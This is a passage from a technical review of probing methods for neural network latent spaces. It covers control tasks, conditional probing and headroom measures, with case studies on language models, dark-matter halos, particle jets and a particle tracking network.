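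The table gives the results for Qwen at 90% agreement. A shift of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score by the average gap between positive and negative texts.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC | Shifts among equally accurate probes | Shift when chosen by AUROC | Shift when chosen to resist the nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
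| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Negative review | Negation, such as "not" | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative review | First person, such as "I" | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Probes with statistically equivalent AUROC could therefore differ several-fold in their sensitivity to the nuisance. A higher AUROC did not reliably indicate lower sensitivity, since the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. Placebo edits had little effect, with median shifts of 0.01 to 0.06.

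The main cause was the probe's training data. In natural reviews, first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative texts, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. But at the same 90% agreement, probes relied more on the first person than on negation. When target and nuisance were unrelated in the training texts, the average shifts of the most accurate probes were within 0.08 of zero for every pair except service and food.

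For the last column, Klein also trained probes after removing the directions in the hidden states that separate the nuisance values. From all the probes, Klein chose the one with the highest AUROC on validation texts where target and nuisance disagreed. This reduced the shift for every pair in both models, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.007 on average. The hidden states therefore contained enough information about the targets without those directions, and much of the sensitivity came from how the standard probes combined the available information.

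A low log loss on the correlated texts wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because a nuisance that agrees with the target 90% of the time can predict it well in those texts.

The service and food results are the largest but the least certain, because only 86 edited pairs passed both checks. Some sensitivity remained after training on uncorrelated texts, with shifts of 0.02 to 0.28 among Qwen's most accurate probes. Klein traced part of this sensitivity to the hidden states, where the directions for service and food partly align, and balanced training data doesn't remove that overlap.

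## Comparing the score with what the input already gives

A probe on the tracking network's 12 numbers may recover the angle of a hit almost perfectly. But the angle is one of the network's three inputs, so a high score shows only that the layers didn't lose it. Similarly, most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe will score well on parts of speech if the latent vector merely identifies the word, even if the network has learned no grammar. To learn about the network from a score, a researcher has to compare it with the score a simpler predictor would get.

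### Untrained networks

One baseline is a network with the same architecture but random weights. If Z₀ is the latent vector of the untrained network, the comparison is

$$I_V(Z\to F) - I_V(Z_0\to F) = H_V(F|Z_0) - H_V(F|Z)$$

The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores measures how much training has helped probes in the family V predict F. The family has to be limited because an unlimited probe would usually score the same on both networks.

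Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied this baseline to ELMo, which gives each word a fixed vector and then adds information about the sentence in two layers. They kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the two layers with an untrained network. A linear probe for 45 parts of speech was 96.3% accurate on the untrained network, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Training made a larger difference when the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. Accuracy on that task was 79.9% on the untrained network, 89.7% on the first layer and 84.5% on the second.

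Training may have improved a network even when it scores almost the same as an untrained one. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported a similar near tie in 2018, but the trained networks did clearly better when the probe had fewer examples to learn from. The pair also found that nearby words were easier to identify from the untrained networks. With enough examples, a probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech, so it only needs a latent space that identifies the word. Comparing trained and untrained networks at several sizes of the probe's training set reveals this effect.

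### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this memorisation directly. Each distinct word receives a random tag, drawn according to the overall frequencies of the real tags, and keeps it in every sentence. Grammar is no help, so the probe has to recognise the word and recall its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

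The control accuracy indicates how well the same probe could have done on the same layer by memorising words.

| Latent space | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
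| ELMo, first layer | Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe gained 0.1 points over the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Reducing it to ten hidden units removed much of its capacity to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not reliably help. The table also shows a difference between the untrained layers and ELMo's second layer, although the two had nearly tied on parts of speech. The probe was worse at identifying words from the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang inferred that its accuracy there depended less on word identity.

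Their method assumes that only the probe can learn a control task, since the tags are random. But each tag is a function of the word, so a latent vector that identifies the word carries full information about the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption by repeating the control task on a randomly initialised model. Accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods, so it depended on the latent space as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, control accuracy was instead higher on the untrained layers.

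Pimentel and colleagues objected to the goal as well. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one control tag.

Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes than for showing what a layer contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still interprets high selectivity as a sign that the latent space encodes the target. The 20.6 points for untrained layers give reason to doubt this, at least for information beyond what the word vectors already provide.

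Control labels can also depend on something other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which position alone can't explain. The average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

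### Control functions and gain

Instead of randomising the labels, Pimentel and colleagues removed information from the latent space. A control function c maps Z to a reduced version of itself. Their main choice took BERT's vector for a word in its sentence, recovered the word, and looked up a vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain is

$$G = I(F;Z) - I(F;c(Z)) = H(F|c(Z)) - H(F|Z)$$

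The gain is never negative, by the data-processing inequality. Since c(Z) is a function of Z, the gain equals I(F;Z|c(Z)), the information that Z adds about F once c(Z) is known. For BERT, the gain measures how much information about F the rest of the sentence adds to what the word itself gives.

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText vectors, which served as the control. For parts of speech, BERT beat the control in only five of eleven languages (Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu). The largest gain was 0.27 bits, or 8.8% of the target's entropy, in Korean. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT beat the control in every language, but by at most 12% of the entropy, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that words are rarely ambiguous enough for parts of speech to be an informative test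 of what a network does with context. This conclusion is about the target variable, so it also applies to models newer than BERT.

The English dependency labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits, of which 1.00 bit remained given the fastText vectors, used as a control, and 0.45 given BERT's. BERT's gain over the control was therefore 12% of the label entropy, but more than half of the uncertainty that remained with the control.

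The estimated gain also depends on how well each probe learned, because it is a difference between two losses. A poor fit to BERT's vectors made the estimate negative in the other six languages, while a poor probe on the control inflates it. Pimentel and colleagues also tried a control that learned a vector for each word from scratch. In theory, this control identifies the word just as fastText does, so the true gain should be the same. But the estimate for English parts of speech rose from 0.16 to 0.41 bits, and the Turkish estimate rose from −0.13 to 0.52. FastText vectors come from training on large amounts of text, which helps a probe with rare words. A baseline therefore needs as much care as the probe on the latent space, or the network will appear more informative than it is.

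### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score creates another problem when the latent space and the baseline contain different parts of F. Suppose F consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and the word alone reveals A. An early layer contains both bits, and a later layer contains only B. Subtracting the word's score of 1 bit gives 1 bit for the early layer and 0 bits for the later one, even though both layers contain B, which the word doesn't reveal.

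Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this with the two-probe method described earlier for correlated targets, using the baseline, O, in place of the other target:

$$I_V(Z\to F\,|\,O) = H_V(F|O) - H_V(F|O,Z)$$

In the example, this gives 1 bit for both layers. It measures what the latent space adds to the baseline, without penalising the latent space for dropping information that the baseline still provides.

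With unlimited probes and a baseline that is a function of Z, conditioning on the baseline and subtracting it give the same gain. They differ for limited probes, because a linear probe, for example, may be unable to recover the word from a deep layer even if the layer's vectors still identify it.

Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline:

| Target | Method | First layer (bits) | Second layer (bits) |
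|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subtracting | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | Conditioning | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | Subtracting | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Dependency label | Conditioning | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer's lead on parts of speech came from easier access to the word. Conditioning halves the lead but doesn't remove it, which partly supports their explanation. In RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers above its word vectors, the part-of-speech information that seemed to be lost in the later layers was mostly information the word vectors already contained. Information from context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for sentiment or for names of people and places.

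### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional score still has no upper reference point. If a layer adds 0.2 bits to the baseline, that could be all the information the input could add or a small part of it. Garg's preprint of October 2026 places each score between two limits, both calculated from the input without using the network.

Let X be the full input and O a chosen set of simple inputs contained in it. For a continuous target, the floor and the ceiling are the highest R² that any predictor could achieve from each:

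$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(F|O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}, \qquad \rho_X^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(F|X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

The headroom is the difference, Δ = ρ_X² − ρ_O². If a probe on the latent space has a score of R², the share of the headroom that it recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_X^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

No probe can exceed the ceiling on the full population, because Z is a function of X. A probe can score below the floor if the latent space has lost some of the simple inputs. Its score is evidence of anything beyond those inputs only if it exceeds the floor.

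Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, for a target that depended partly on the amount of sequencing per cell and partly on how much a gene's activity varied between cells. In one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81, but the amount of sequencing alone gave a floor of 0.60. In another, the probe's R² was 0.57 and the floor was 0.13. Although the R² values differed, the network recovered similar shares of the headroom above the floor, 57% and 52%.

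### The meta-analysis experiment

Garg's main experiment used a task in which the exact floor and ceiling can be calculated. The task was meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study i reports an effect and a sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects how imprecise the study is. The true effects also differ between studies, with an unreported variance τ². The best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so a network that combines the studies well needs to infer τ² from how widely the effects scatter.

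Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect from 32 studies, then probed them for the logarithm of the total weight:

$$F = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The simple inputs were the reported variances, and the full input added the reported effects. Garg then changed the population so that sampling variance, instead of differences between studies, caused most of the scatter. For the largest transformer, averaged over five training runs, the results were:

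| | Original population | Shifted population |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The ceiling fell along with R², while the share of headroom rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which is within the variation between runs. The shifted data contained less information about F, and the network kept about the same proportion of it, so the drop in R² does not show that the network's representation failed. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading here, because with linear probes the gain from adding Z to the simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31, almost exactly in line with the headroom.

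These results apply to the latent space, not to the network's final answers. The error of those answers rose twelvefold and was about twice that of an estimator that already knows τ². Garg didn't calculate the lowest error achievable without knowing τ², so it is unclear how much of the increase the network could have avoided.

### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Suppose F depends on the simple inputs and on a hidden variable θ, which the network has to infer from the rest of the input. In the meta-analysis, θ is τ². The headroom measures how far the best prediction of F moves when the rest of the input becomes available:

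$$\Delta\,\mathrm{Var}(F) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[F|X] - \mathbb{E}[F|O]\big)^2\Big]$$

The prediction hardly moves if F barely depends on θ, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. If L(O) is the fastest rate at which F can change with θ for given simple inputs, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta|O)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

The simple inputs then predict nearly everything that the full input does, so the floor rises towards the ceiling. This happens in the meta-analysis when every σᵢ² is much larger than τ², because adding τ² to each σᵢ² barely changes the weights.

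The prediction also stays put if the input reveals little about θ. Garg calls this weak identification, and it lowers the ceiling towards the floor. If changing θ can change F by at most M for given simple inputs, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;\theta\,|\,O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

with the information in nats. The proof starts from the fact that the prediction can move by at most M times the distance between the probabilities of θ before and after seeing the full input. Pinsker's inequality limits the square of that distance to half the KL divergence, and the average KL divergence is the conditional mutual information.

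In the shifted meta-analysis, the rise in the floor accounts for about a fifth of the lost headroom and the fall in the ceiling accounts for the rest, so weak identification was the main cause. When studies are noisier, the scatter of their effects gives less information about τ².

When headroom is close to zero, a probe can't provide evidence about whether the network infers θ, however high its score. The solution is to find inputs for which θ matters and can be inferred from the data.

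### Four published studies of language models

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known claims about language models. The simple inputs were surface descriptions of the text, such as counts of short letter sequences. In principle, the spelling of a city's name identifies the city, so a perfect predictor could look up its location. The floor is therefore what a model without outside knowledge could learn from the probe's own training examples. The headroom is what the language model can add from its training or by computation. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which is exact for the board game Othello and the highest possible value for the other claims.

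| Target | Surface description | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide (R²) | Spelling | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City (R²) | Spelling | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello square: black, white or empty (accuracy) | Disc placement | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty (accuracy) | Disc placement | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
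| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | Wording | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender (accuracy) | Wording | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

**Places and dates.** Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the locations of named places. The claim held for the world and for the United States, where the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom. It did not hold for New York City, because borough names and numbers in the text provided as much information about location as the probes recovered. For dates, the larger model recovered 86% of the headroom for works of entertainment and 58% for historical figures.

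**Othello.** Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves and reported that it represents the board. Playing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so Garg built a floor that records who placed each disc but ignores flips. A linear probe for the absolute colours scored below this floor. A nonlinear probe scored 0.89, recovering 45% of the headroom. Neel Nanda and colleagues had shown that linear probes work better if the labels are relative to the player about to move. With those labels, the linear probe recovered 92% of the headroom, which is strong evidence that the network tracks the flips. Garg trained these probes on the released network, with fewer examples than the original studies used.

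**Truth.** Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in latent space that separate true statements from false ones. Within their datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicted truth with at least 97% accuracy, so high probe scores there are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from training a probe on one subject and testing it on another, as in the table, where wording predicted truth no better than chance. But probes did not always transfer. One trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations was 75% accurate on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 37% on the 70-billion-parameter one.

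Yida Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2's hidden states. Predictions from the wording alone were 92% to 98% accurate, and none of the probes was clearly better. The conversations came from language models playing users with assigned attributes, so the text was full of cues to those attributes. These scores can't establish or rule out that Llama-2 has a model of its user.

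### Floors and ceilings as conditional entropies

The same scale works in bits. The floor is the information in the simple inputs, H(F) − H(F|O), and the ceiling is the information in the full input, H(F) − H(F|X). Subtracting them cancels H(F), so

$$\text{headroom} = H(F|O) - H(F|X) = I(F;X|O)$$

$$U = \frac{H(F|O) - H(F|Z)}{H(F|O) - H(F|X)}$$

If the latent space has dropped part of the simple inputs, H(F|Z) can exceed H(F|O), which makes the share negative. Replacing H(F|Z) with H(F|O,Z) gives the conditional version, I(F;Z|O)/I(F;X|O), which lies between 0 and 1 when computed from exact values. Garg proves the equivalent result for R².

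H(F) cancels in this ratio, so it also works for continuous targets, for which the uncertainty coefficient failed. The ratio fails only when the input determines a continuous target exactly, such as the angle of a hit, because the headroom in bits is then infinite unless O also determines the target.

For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated 0.39 bits of remaining uncertainty given the word's fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's. Nobody knows how much would remain given the full sentence and a perfect predictor. If the answer is zero, BERT removes 0.16/0.39, or 41%, of the uncertainty that fastText leaves and the full sentence could remove. If it is 0.1 bits, the share is 55%. BERT's vectors remove 94% of the total entropy, but the word alone would have removed most of that, so either share is more informative about BERT.

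The share depends on whether it is computed in bits or in R². Converting the meta-analysis scores to bits with ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) gives a share of 0.59 in the original population and 0.78 in the shifted one, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 in R². The logarithm stretches the scale near R² = 1, so the gap between R² values of 0.64 and 0.82 counts for more in bits. Garg's conclusion that the share didn't fall holds on both scales, but anyone reporting a share has to state which scale it uses.

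### Choosing and estimating the limits

Choosing a floor means judging which explanations are too simple to be interesting, and the choice can reverse a result. For the absolute colours in Othello, Garg tried three sets of simple inputs. With only the move number and the position of the square, the floor was 0.62 and the linear probe recovered 33% of the headroom. Adding the last few moves raised the floor to 0.66 and lowered the share to 24%. With the full record of disc placement, the share was −30%, meaning the probe scored below the floor. Including a rough estimate of some of the flips would raise the floor further.

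Garg recommends choosing the simple inputs before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of increasingly informative floors when there is no obvious choice. The series can also show that the result depends little on which floor is used. For a network trained on molecules, four floors for one orbital energy gave shares between 0.69 and 0.71.

Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate both limits by training predictors, and an imperfect predictor makes either limit too low, which inflates the share. In the original meta-analysis population, linear regression put the ceiling at 0.63, while the exact value was 0.82. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, but it recovered only 73% of the exact headroom. The predictors for the floor and ceiling should therefore be at least as strong as the probe on the latent space. Setting an unknown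 ceiling to its maximum, as Garg did for the language models, avoids the inflation caused by a low ceiling but makes a good latent space look worse if the input leaves F uncertain.

When the headroom is small, even small errors change the share a lot. For the user's education, the floor was 0.97 and the probe's accuracy was 0.96, which gives a share of −0.24 when computed from the unrounded values. The two differ by only about one percentage point, well within the uncertainty of the floor. In such cases it is better to report the floor and the score without the share.

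## Case studies with known physical variables

These measurements work well in physics because simulations record the target variables exactly and many of the networks have small latent spaces. The halo and jet studies below match latent coordinates to physical variables with few serious problems. An unpublished analysis of the tracking network shows how a plausible score can come from the choice of data.

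### Dark-matter halos

Galaxies form inside halos, which are clumps of dark matter that gravity holds together. A halo's density profile gives its average density at each distance from the centre. Astronomers often describe this profile with the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) formula, which has one parameter for the halo's overall size and another, the concentration, for how tightly its mass gathers towards the centre.

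Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, asked how many numbers a network needs to predict a profile, and what those numbers mean. Their network works in three steps:

1. An encoder takes a cube of 131 × 131 × 131 density values around the halo and outputs a mean and a width for each latent coordinate.
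2. The network draws a random value for each coordinate from a Gaussian with that mean and width.
3. A decoder takes these values and a distance from the centre, and predicts the density at that distance.

The decoder receives information about the halo only through the latent space. The random draw also keeps the mutual information finite, unlike in most trained networks.

The training loss is the squared error of the predicted log density plus a penalty for latent distributions that differ from independent standard Gaussians. A strong penalty makes the coordinates more independent but the predictions less accurate. Lucie-Smith and colleagues therefore began with a weak penalty and increased it once the error had stopped falling. They trained the network on halos from three simulations and tested it on a fourth.

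Two latent coordinates were enough to predict a halo's density profile out to the virial radius, the halo's conventional edge, as accurately as the NFW formula fits it. Predicting the profile out to twice that radius required three coordinates. A fourth hardly improved the predictions and shared almost no information with the density at any radius.

To interpret the three coordinates, Lucie-Smith and colleagues used kernel density estimates to calculate the mutual information between each coordinate and the density at each distance. The first coordinate was most informative at about 0.3 virial radii, the second beyond the virial radius, and the third near it. The mutual information between any two coordinates was only about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits), so they were close to independent.

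They also changed one coordinate at a time and observed how the predicted profile changed. Changing the first coordinate raised or lowered the density by a similar factor at every distance, although its mutual information with the density fell rapidly towards the outskirts. These results are compatible because infalling matter causes most of the variation between halos in the outskirts, so the first coordinate explains a smaller share of it there. A coordinate that affects the density can therefore have low mutual information with it where other causes of variation are large.

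Lucie-Smith and colleagues repeated the estimates with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the pattern stayed the same. Piras and colleagues later checked it on 4,332 halos using their Gaussian-mixture estimator. Their values were closer to the narrow-bandwidth kernel estimates where the information was high, and to the wide-bandwidth estimates where it was low. No single bandwidth was therefore right for the whole curve, but the interpretation of the three coordinates didn't depend on the choice.

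### The history of a halo

The network's training data contained only present-day halos. Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen (2023), in *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks*, tested whether the latent coordinates still carried information about how the halos had grown. They traced each halo back through 91 saved stages of its simulation and used the Gaussian-mixture estimator to compare its growth with the coordinates.

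The first coordinate shared 2.07 ± 0.01 nats with the halo's present mass, or 2.99 bits. If the relation were Gaussian, this would correspond to an R² of 0.984. The other two coordinates were related to a halo's history in different ways:

- **Inner shape.** This coordinate was informative about how much of its present mass the halo had already gathered at early times, and also about its later growth rate. The NFW concentration gave a similar picture, and was even more informative about early growth.
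- **Outer shape.** This coordinate was informative about the growth rate over the past 5 billion years or so, which is roughly the time that matter takes to cross a halo.

By the data-processing inequality, any information about the past in the latent space must already be in the present-day density. The result is therefore mainly a finding about halos, and one can check it without the network. Lucie-Smith and colleagues checked the inner-shape coordinate this way by measuring the density at 0.1 and 0.9 virial radii. Of the two, only the inner density was informative about early growth. The density near the edge was informative about the later growth rate, while the inner density hardly was.

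Total mass is unlikely to explain the scores of the second and third coordinates, even though low-mass halos tend to form earlier. The first coordinate contains most of the information about mass, and the other two are nearly independent of it.

Lucie-Smith and colleagues concluded that the network had recovered the known link between early growth and the inner profile, and that a single number linked to recent growth describes the outer profile. Both conclusions fit the measurements. The team also suggested that similar histories give halos similar profiles, since the coordinates contain comparable amounts of information about both. This is more speculative, because similar amounts of mutual information don't establish a cause.

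### Stellar spectra

Interpretation is harder when the latent space is larger. Piras and colleagues also studied a network that Nima Sedaghat and colleagues had trained on about 7,000 spectra, mostly of stars. They examined the six of its 128 latent coordinates that varied most between spectra. One was closely related to the star's velocity towards or away from Earth, and another was related to both temperature and mass. Metallicity, the share of elements heavier than helium, had no strong relation to any of the six, although it could be encoded in the other 122 or in a combination of coordinates.

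Sedaghat and colleagues used histograms with 40 bins per axis, and Piras and colleagues suspected that these overestimated some of the weaker relations, such as those with metallicity. The bias formula for histograms supports this, since it gives an average mutual information estimate of about 0.16 bits for 7,000 samples of unrelated variables that fill the bins evenly.

### Quark and gluon jets

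Quarks and gluons produced in a collision turn into narrow sprays of particles called jets. Gluons radiate more, so their jets usually contain more particles and are wider. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) studied ParticleNet-Lite, a network that distinguishes the two kinds of jet. They trained it on 400,000 simulated jets and analysed the 64 numbers it computes for each jet just before its final classification layers.

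Vent and colleagues first applied principal component analysis, which rotates the latent space so that the first axis has the largest possible variance and each later axis has the largest variance possible at right angles to the earlier ones. A classifier using only the first five components matched the full network's AUROC of 0.902, and one using only the first three exceeded 0.89. They then compared the components with jet observables, the quantities physicists already use to describe jets.

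They estimated mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method and compared it with the value for a Gaussian relation with the same correlation. The table shows some of their results, converted to bits. "Corrected" means they subtracted multiples of other observables to remove linear correlations, including the one with the number of particles.

| Component | Jet observable | Estimated information (bits) | Gaussian value (bits) |
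|---|---|---|---|
| First | Number of particles | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| First | Number of particles combined with diversity of particle types | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| First | Width | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| First | Width, corrected | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Second | Width, corrected | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Third | How the particles share the momentum, corrected | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The first component largely follows the number of particles in the jet, the second the jet's width, and the third how its particles share the momentum. The fourth has no clear match, and the fifth is related to the fraction of the energy that charged particles carry.

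Width shows why a linear correction isn't always enough. After the correction for particle number, width still shares 0.31 bits with the first component, about a third of the original value, although Vent and colleagues state that little information remains. The corrected width and the component are almost uncorrelated, so the subtraction removed the linear relation but left a curved one. Conditional mutual information, given the number of particles, would directly measure the information width adds.

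The quoted errors also leave out sampling noise. Vent and colleagues averaged estimates with 3, 5, 7 and 12 neighbours, all from the same jets, and reported the standard deviation of the four estimates, which was below 0.001 bits for the number of particles. This shows that the number of neighbours hardly matters. For a Gaussian relation this strong, sampling noise with 100,000 jets would give a standard error of about 0.004 bits. None of the main conclusions depends on differences that small.

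Comparing scores between components calls for caution because a component can be informative about an observable and still matter little for the classification. Vent and colleagues warn against such comparisons for a different reason, which is that each component has a different entropy and so a different maximum score. That reason isn't valid for continuous components, because multiplying a component by ten changes its differential entropy but not its mutual information with any other variable.

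To check whether the interpretation depended on the linear method, they trained a second network to compress the 64 numbers into three while still classifying the jets and reconstructing the original numbers. The order and signs of the three coordinates changed across ten training runs, but after alignment, the coordinates' correlations with the observables were mostly stable.

The known observables don't explain everything the tagger uses. A classifier given the number of particles alone had an AUROC of 0.841, and classifiers given seven observables reached 0.874 to 0.884, below the tagger's 0.902.

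Running the same analysis on an untrained network would also be useful. The momentum shares of a jet's particles add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of particles. ParticleNet-Lite averages over particles, so even random weights may produce a component that varies with the number of particles.

### A momentum score from single hits

The tracking network introduced at the start is a harder case. It turns the coordinates of one hit (r, φ and z) into 12 numbers, and its training loss penalises placing hits from the same particle far apart or hits from different particles close together.

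Couthures proposed measuring the 12 numbers with conditional entropy in slides for a group meeting in November 2024 and reported further tests in December and January. The slides describe work in progress, and Couthures identified several of the problems discussed below.

The first scores for the whole latent space came from kernel density estimates with a bandwidth of 0.5. Couthures called the score "information coverage", another name for the uncertainty coefficient. The coverage was 0.54 for the particle's momentum components p_y and p_z, where z is the beam direction, and between 0.51 and 0.55 for p_x and the transverse momentum, p_T. It was 0.38 for v_y and v_z, two coordinates of the point where the particle was produced.

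The score for p_T is the most suspicious. Transverse momentum is the size of the momentum at right angles to the beam, and physicists measure it from how much a magnetic field bends the particle's path. A week earlier, Couthures had noted that a network applied to one hit at a time has "no curvature (q, pT) information", where q is the charge. By the data-processing inequality, the 12 numbers can contain no more information about p_T than the hit's position does.

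A hit's position contains some information about the particle's transverse momentum, p_T, because particles with low p_T curl up before they reach the outer detector layers. In a 2-tesla field, a particle from the beam axis needs a p_T of at least about 0.3 GeV to get 1 metre away from the axis. A hit far from the axis therefore rules out the lowest values of p_T, but it barely distinguishes between the higher ones.

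The individual momentum components differ from p_T because a hit's position shows roughly which way the particle was travelling. Suppose p_x and p_y are independent Gaussians with equal variance, and the hit's angle φ gives the exact direction of the transverse momentum. Then φ carries 1.69 bits about p_y but none about p_T. A clearly positive score for p_y is therefore reasonable.

The coverage for p_T is almost the same as for p_y, although we would expect it to be much lower. Coverage scores have different denominators, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the scores reflect something other than the physics of single hits.

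One possible cause is the bandwidth, h. Couthures notes that the coverage "varies with h", so 0.54 isn't a property of the network alone. Another possible cause is the units. If the calculation used differential entropy, switching from GeV to MeV would lower the coverage from 0.54 to 0.18 for a momentum with 5 bits of entropy in GeV.

### One event or many

A third possible cause is the set of hits used for scoring. In particle physics, an event is the set of particles recorded together when beams cross. In December, Couthures scored single latent coordinates using 14,183 hits from one event. If the November scores also came from one event, the high coverage for momentum is easy to explain.

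Within one event, each hit has its own position and belongs to a particular particle with a particular momentum. Anyone with a list of that event's hits could look up a position and read off the momentum. In another event, a different particle can pass through the same place with a different momentum. If E is the identity of the event and X is the position of the hit, then

$$H(p_T|X,E) \approx 0, \qquad H(p_T|X) \approx H(p_T)$$

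The second relation ignores the small amount of information position gives about p_T. Analysing a single event fixes E, so it measures the first quantity instead of the second. The data-processing inequality still holds, because in a population of one event the input also determines the momentum.

Training the network strengthens this effect by moving hits from the same particle close together. In November, Couthures observed that one latent coordinate had "Learned to isolate some particles".

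A simple model shows how many events it takes to remove the effect. Divide p_T into 16 equally common ranges, which gives it 4 bits of entropy, and assume that it has no relation to position. Suppose also that each small region of the latent space contains the hits of one particle per event. Counting the momentum values in each region then gives these average results:

| Events | Apparent information (bits) | Apparent coverage |
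|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.54 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The true information is zero in every row. Extra hits from the same particles wouldn't change these values, which depend on the number of different particles in each region.

Couthures noticed a symptom of this problem. One of the December scores "Should be close to 0", according to the slide, because any particle can hit any detector cell. It wasn't, and Couthures took this as a sign of "not enough data". That diagnosis is right if "data" means events. In January, Couthures repeated the single-coordinate scores with seven events and 118,115 hits. This is an improvement, but seven events still leave a large spurious score in the simple model.

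The December slides also include random targets with uniform, normal and Poisson distributions, which are useful for finding bias in the estimator. But if each hit received its own random value, these targets can't show whether the score depends on recognising particles, for the same reason that ordinary shuffling can't.

### The Gaussian test

Estimating the coverage of one target by all 12 latent coordinates requires a joint density in 13 dimensions. Couthures tested whether this was feasible by drawing 10,000 points from Gaussian distributions, whose entropy is known exactly. One method put the points into a histogram with 20 bins per axis. The other fitted a kernel density to the 10,000 points, drew 10 billion new points from it and put those into a histogram. The results, in nats, were:

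| Method | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 13 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 3.91 | 5.09 | 6.26 | 7.41 | 18.45 |
| Histogram | 3.82 | 4.43 | 4.30 | 3.68 | −3.21 |
| Kernel density, then histogram | 4.02 | 5.21 | 6.30 | 7.23 | 18.43 |

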